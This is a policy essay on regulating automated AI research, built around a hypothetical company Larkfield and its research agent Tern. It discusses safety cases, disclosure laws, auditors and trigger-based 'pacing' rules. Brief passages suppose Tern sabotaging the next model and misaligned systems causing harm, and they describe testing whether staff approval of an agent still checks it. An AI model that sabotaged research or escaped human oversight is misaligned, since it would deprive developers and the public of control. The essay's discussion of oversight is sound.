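Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if they develop very powerful AI within a few years. He used "high-assurance" to mean a thorough argument that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. He thought that the science wasn't mature enough and that companies in a race wouldn't stop just because they couldn't make the argument.

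The record since then mostly supports him. Anthropic's rating got worse in August and the company carried on, while OpenAI describes proper safety cases as something to build towards. OpenAI's pause is some evidence against his view, but the company paused in response to an incident rather than a failed safety case.

If Greenblatt is right, an approval rule with a high standard would amount to a ban on further development, perhaps for many years. The AI Futures Project would accept that, since it wants companies to hold off when their cases are weak. Politicians who voted for the rule as a paperwork requirement might not expect it to halt development, and would come under great pressure to lower the standard. Publication and review requirements don't have this problem, because a weak case is still useful if it shows a government which sub-claim has failed. Anthropic also disclosed a good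 deal in its August report that the public wouldn't otherwise have known.

### Whether anyone can judge risk in advance

Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that developers can't establish much about a model's safety by testing it before anyone uses it. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that whether a model is safe depends mostly on who uses it, for what, and with what defences around it. For example, a model can't distinguish a supplier from a fraudster when either asks it to write a polite email to an accounts department. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put more effort into defences outside the model.

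This objection is strong against a safety case for a public chatbot, which has to cover millions of strangers. It is weaker against Tern's, because Larkfield knows who uses Tern, which code it can change and who checks the changes. A safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, so it includes the context that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing from tests of models alone. Safety cases may be easiest to write for internal deployment.

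Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about the limits of foresight. As Anthropic found with Mythos Preview, some faults appear only once staff are using a model, so a safety case written beforehand would miss them. Larkfield could allow for this by first permitting Tern only to read code, then to suggest changes, and later to make them. It would revise the safety case at each step and set an expiry date for each permission. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of how people come to trust a technology, but Larkfield would have to do it deliberately, while a competitor might give its agent all three permissions on the first day.

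## Which measures are justified before the evidence is in

If Larkfield extends Tern's permissions one at a time and a competitor grants them all at once, Larkfield may fall behind because it was careful. A law could hold both companies to the same standard, but lawmakers would have to write it before anyone knows whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion. Dean Ball thinks this uncertainty is the most important fact policymakers face.

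In February 2026 Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, illustrated how widely the effects of automated AI research could vary. Anthropic's chief executive has said that each leading lab makes its algorithms about 400% more efficient every year. That annual gain would rise to 480% if automated researchers sped it up by a fifth, and to 800% if they doubled it. It would reach 4,000% if ten times as many researchers found ten times as many improvements, though Ball thinks this unlikely. A rule that suits the first case could be far from adequate in the last.

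### Resilience and nonproliferation

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed two tests for acting under this kind of uncertainty. The first is robustness, meaning a policy should still help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. The second, from liberal political theory, is that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who finds the case for catastrophic misalignment unconvincing could reject a licence requirement that depends on it, but would have much less reason to reject spending on hospital cybersecurity.

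They don't think policymakers can simply compromise between the two views, because a defence against one future can make the other more dangerous. Their main example is nonproliferation, or policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. Nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also leave fewer companies in the market. If thousands of applications then relied on one model, a single flaw could expose them all, much as shared flaws in Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s.

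Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm from any source. They consider most resilience policies "no regret" because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. Examples include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, building technical expertise in government, and requiring transparency from developers. They also cautiously recommend promoting open models, even though that policy fails their own robustness test and, they admit, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course on it.

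The test of reasonable rejection is also less neutral than it looks. A company can reasonably object to a restriction based on a danger it doesn't believe in, but so can people outside the company who bear a risk that nobody asked them about, as METR argued about unreleased models. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on the government because it has the power to coerce, a respectable principle that nonetheless favours whoever is already acting.

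### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In that essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harms that people expect but haven't yet seen.
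2. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses the normal process of lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive policy would also work. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors into private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The government wanted to stop criminals from hiding their messages, but the restrictions burdened everyone else too. Courts and later officials rolled them back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

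Kapoor and Narayanan were mainly discussing restrictions on releasing models, and their criteria give a different answer for internal deployment. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring Larkfield to get approval before Tern could edit training code. The law would be precautionary, but it would not have the other two features. If Tern sabotaged the next model, there would be no outside criminal to blame, so the burden would fall on the company responsible for the harm. Congress would also have acted through the normal process. An emergency order keeping a finished model from the public could have all three features.

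A narrower law might not be very precautionary. Requiring companies to test an agent's containment before connecting it to the internet would respond to harm that has already happened, in the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. The case for requiring approval of all internal research use depends much more on harms that nobody has seen.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about where restrictions would end. They expect nonproliferation to need ever stricter enforcement, because rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. They ask its supporters to state their limits, including whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or stop researchers from moving abroad. This is a fair demand, and Plan A answers it in detail, but its answer involves controlling nearly all the world's AI chips, which will not reassure anyone who fears that restrictions will keep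 expanding.

### The cost of waiting

On the fast-takeoff view, waiting for proof is risky. Winter and Bullock make this argument in *Radical Optionality* (2026) without assuming that an intelligence explosion is likely. They see a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. If they start only once the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

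Suppose an inspectorate takes three years to build, and clear evidence of an intelligence explosion arrives one year before the inspectorate is needed. If work started only then, the inspectorate would be two years late. If AI had tripled the speed of algorithmic research by the time the inspectorate was needed, companies would make six years of ordinary algorithmic progress in those two years.

Winter and Bullock nevertheless oppose a licensing system now, because governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. They want governments to prepare to regulate but avoid heavy regulation for now. Because the stakes are high, they would spend almost unlimited public money on that preparation, even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it.

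Narayanan and Kapoor reject that sort of calculation because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. But they can support much of the same preparation without it. For example, officials who understand AI would be useful even if its effects took decades to arrive. The two pairs would probably disagree more about how much to spend than about whether to prepare at all.

Preparation also has a political risk. An agency built for an emergency may look for reasons to use its powers, or a later president may use them for something else. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that good policy must be "somewhat user-agnostic", because the people who write a policy won't always have allies in office. That is a reason to start with powers to collect information, which a hostile administration could abuse less easily than a power to halt research.

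Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, combined several of these concerns in five criteria for policies on automated research. A policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
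4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries; and
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's robustness test. The fourth is the hardest for a national law to meet, because a law that slowed only American companies would favour Chinese ones. Fist and colleagues also give sceptics a reason to act early. If automated research caused a serious scare and the government had no plan, the public might demand a much cruder measure, such as a ban on new AI data centres.

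### What the two camps agreed

In July 2025 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop attended by Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also there, then drafted a joint statement with Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland, which Asterisk published that November.

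The statement has eleven points, and the first five are mostly forecasts. The authors agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and would stop doing so if strong AGI came within a decade. They expected AI to beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

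They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* only barely agreed with the first forecast, as their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. The Riemann hypothesis proof that Williams reported in November 2026 is some evidence against the second, although a mathematician worked with Claude on it.

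The other six points concern policy:

- **Alignment remains unsolved.** People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- **Current AI should not control critical systems autonomously.** These include data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.
- **Transparency, auditing and reporting help.** Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and should publish detailed reports on why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors should regularly evaluate systems during training and at the end of it. Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside safety researchers need legal safe harbours.
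- **Governments need the expertise to follow AI.** They should be able to evaluate models and coordinate defences.
- **The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.** It brings benefits and shows people where AI fails.
- **A secret intelligence explosion would be bad.** Governments should watch for one, and information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents should reach the public quickly.

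The audits would begin during training, before a model's release and perhaps before staff had used it. Current American state laws don't require that. The paper also says AI "should not be allowed" to control technology companies autonomously, which sounds like a prohibition, but it doesn't specify who would enforce it.

The statement doesn't include licences, approval before internal use or limits on the speed of research, which are the main measures that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unnecessary or premature. They support much of what it does include, and in May 2026 they complained that the federal government had still taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours, even though both camps wanted it.

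### Where the agreement ends

The table applies these tests to six measures, from the least restrictive to the most.

| Measure | If AI's effects come slowly | If takeoff is fast | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes ordinary faults and broken promises | May give the only warning | Support | Support |
| Capability disclosure | Helps defenders prepare, at some cost in secrecy | Lets the public react sooner | Support | Support |
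| Reports to government | Build useful expertise | Give warning, if they arrive in time | Support | Support |
| Outside audit | Checks companies' safety claims | Checks claims about models nobody outside can use | Support | Support |
| Approval before internal use | Delays research, perhaps for nothing | Could stop a dangerous model early | Oppose licensing in general | Want strong safety cases first |
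| Limits on research speed | Delay products and may protect the leading companies | Buy time for safety work | Oppose broad restrictions, though Narayanan sees closed research loops as a possible target | Support, through an international deal |

Whistleblower protection passes almost every test. It restricts no research, and a right to go to court is still of some use when the executive branch is hostile. Disclosure is a greater burden on companies, but it produces the evidence needed to judge the stronger measures. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) made this case for a disclosure law. The company wrote that agreeing on standards could take years and that testing methods become outdated within months, so governments should start with disclosure and use what they learn to decide whether more rules are warranted.

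Disclosure also makes resilience possible, because a hospital can't prepare for a new kind of cyberattack if nobody has told it that a model can carry one out. Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer in *We need to know what's happening with AI* that companies should disclose such capabilities closer to when they notice them. For internal models, that could be months before release. One reader replied that calls for transparency had become a mantra and that the hard part was sharing information without leaking it to rivals or hostile states.

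The two camps disagree about an approval rule. If the diffusion view is right, the rule would delay useful research and give officials power over an industry for little benefit, but if the fast-takeoff view is right, going without it might be an irreversible mistake. The rule therefore can't be a "no regret" measure, however well Congress writes it. Somebody has to decide which mistake would be worse, and the tests don't settle that.

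### Ball's case for auditors

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball (2026) supports the first four measures in the table but not the last two. He thinks the results of automated AI research could range from noticeably better models every month or two to something like superintelligence within months or a couple of years of that research beginning in earnest. Even so, he opposes mandatory safety standards for now, because he doubts that officials could design any that improved on what the companies already do. He also expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible and which are desirable.

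This last point is awkward in the high-end case, since the AI helping to write the standards would be the same AI that needed them. Ball doesn't want to trust companies blindly in the meantime, though. He likes that SB 53 lets companies write their own safety plans, but he considers it a serious weakness that nobody checks whether they follow them. Investors believe the income Walmart reports because auditors have examined its books, but there is no equivalent check on the safety policies AI companies publish.

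As a result, disputes over whether a company has complied are argued in public. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model since SB 53's transparency rules took effect. Within 24 hours the Midas Project, an AI safety group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law and could owe millions in fines. Ball took no side, but he thought the dispute showed why a trusted party was needed to settle such questions.

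Ball would have private organisations do the verification under federal oversight. An insurer might require a company to pass verification before covering its legal liabilities, so the system could begin without a new law. Ball estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. For the smallest company that qualifies as large under SB 53, 0.1% would be $500,000. METR's October assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year, so a serious review might well fit within that budget, though a permanent team of auditors would not.

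Ball acknowledges that auditors could become too friendly with the companies, lobby with them against new competitors, or turn the work into box-ticking. He also disclosed that he advises organisations working on AI verification and insurance and holds a small equity stake in one. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. These interests are a reason to examine the details of his plan carefully, but the general idea has much wider support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Ball co-wrote with many others, calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies. His co-authors include Stix, Pistillo and Casper, who have all written about the dangers of internal deployment.

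### Opposition to disclosure rules

Some sceptics reject even the mildest of these rules. Winter and Bullock cite Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who favours "permissionless innovation". He wants the government to do little beyond enforcing existing laws and helping industry write voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock reply that this position usually depends on doubting that AI will become very capable. Few people would apply it to a technology with the military importance of nuclear weapons.

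Most of the organised opposition to SB 53 had more practical reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Anthropic and the AI Futures Project among the bill's supporters. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators made changes. The three groups objected that:

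- quarterly summaries of internal risk were unnecessary, and could help criminals or foreign governments if they got out of the state's hands;
- California already protected people who reported lawbreaking, while a "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, especially in research;
- a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, with no period in which to correct it; and
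- the bill missed small developers of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek.

None of these objections depends on AI spreading slowly. The security objection is the strongest, although a short summary reveals much less than model weights or code. The objection about fines has some merit too, and a period for correcting honest mistakes would do the public little harm. Legislators had already made large concessions by dropping independent audits, removing contractors from the whistleblower rules, making the internal risk assessments confidential and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

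Martinez (2025) identified a more technical problem. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from documents they publish, but apparently not from those they send only to the state. An internal risk assessment may contain another company's data covered by a confidentiality agreement, and the developer could be liable for passing it on. Since the law requires only a summary, a careful developer could probably leave such data out. Lawmakers could also extend the right to redact to these submissions.

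Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies feared what might follow from SB 53. OpenAI warned legislators against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, looked like a simple requirement but led to long court battles that held up building across the state. The comparison is a good reason not to let any opponent sue to stop a training run. But SB 53 doesn't allow such suits, and a year later OpenAI was asking California to strengthen it.

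The White House objected on different grounds. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify the burdensome ones. According to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025), these were to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. If courts accepted that argument broadly, it would threaten the least restrictive measures in the table but not some of the stronger ones. But public companies already have to publish their accounts, so compulsory disclosure can't be unconstitutional in every case.

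Other critics think disclosure does too little. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and that environmental impact statements haven't halted ecological damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a first step but "mere transparency". The historical examples show that publishing a risk won't control it unless somebody has the power and the will to act on the information, though they don't show how much worse things would have been without disclosure.

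### Rules that wait for a trigger

A conditional rule, which would take effect only when some indicator reached a stated level, might let the two camps agree on restrictions without first agreeing on a forecast. Someone who is confident that AI will never make research ten times as fast gives up little by accepting such a rule, and someone who expects it to happen gets a law that is ready in time.

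The idea gained support in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported that the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

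The statement didn't define "pace", so Fist and colleagues proposed a definition. The government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, officials would consider ways to encourage it to move staff and computing power to products, safety research or resilience. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues want guidelines ready in advance, but don't think current evidence justifies using them and wouldn't yet ask anyone to commit to following them.

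The difficulty is choosing an indicator. Fist and colleagues offer several purely as illustrations, including:

- models improving by more than a set amount in a given time;
- an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, such as RSA;
- an AI system designing an effective biological weapon that someone could make with cheap commercial equipment; and
- misaligned systems causing more than a set amount of harm over a given period.

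A threshold based on benchmarks would probably not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor. In the joint statement, they said benchmarks are poor measures of whether AI can do a real job, whereas the *AI 2027* team considered some of them important evidence about automated research. A threshold based on harm would suit Narayanan and Kapoor better, because it would no longer be precautionary. But if the first serious harm is irreversible, as some people fear, that threshold could come too late.

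The most promising candidate is the closing of the research loop, which Narayanan considers a more tractable target than computing power. A member of the AI Futures Project, commenting on Ball's post in February, also saw the danger there. The commenter thought AI was then speeding up research by less than 50%, because it could do only parts of the work, and expected a dramatic acceleration at around full automation. Both camps think closing the loop would matter, though they disagree about what would follow.

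Since the loop may close gradually, a rule could require a test of whether human approval still makes a difference. Larkfield's staff accept nine in ten of Tern's recommendations about which experiments to scale up. An inspector could mix 40 deliberately flawed recommendations in with the real ones. If staff rejected 36 of them, they would still be exercising judgement, but if they accepted 36, their usual rate, their approval would mean almost nothing. This test is harder to fake than a count of approvals, though staff might read more carefully if they knew it was under way.

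A poor result could first bring in outside auditors and more frequent reports rather than an immediate ban. The company would need approval only if the auditors confirmed that people had lost control of the research. A false alarm would take some of the company's time and money but wouldn't stop its work. Companies would also have less reason to hide a bad result than if it triggered an automatic shutdown.

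Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large AI developers, not particular models or their uses. This approach suits internal deployment because it would cover a company before it released anything. The business groups that criticised SB 53 preferred to focus on the model and quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which warned that thresholds based on a company's size could miss small developers of powerful models. A rule about automated research could reasonably start with large companies, which have the computing power to run thousands of research agents, and add a smaller one if its models caught up.

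An American rule of this kind could work with ordinary legal penalties, but a speed limit shared with China would need a way to check that both countries obeyed it. Fist and colleagues describe devices that would record a data centre's power use to infer whether it was training models or running finished ones, and spot checks that would rerun a small sample of its work. None of this technology is mature, and by their account barely 50 people in the world work on it. Without the technology, they warn, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. They want the government and industry to fund the research now, which would cost little even if the limit were never needed.
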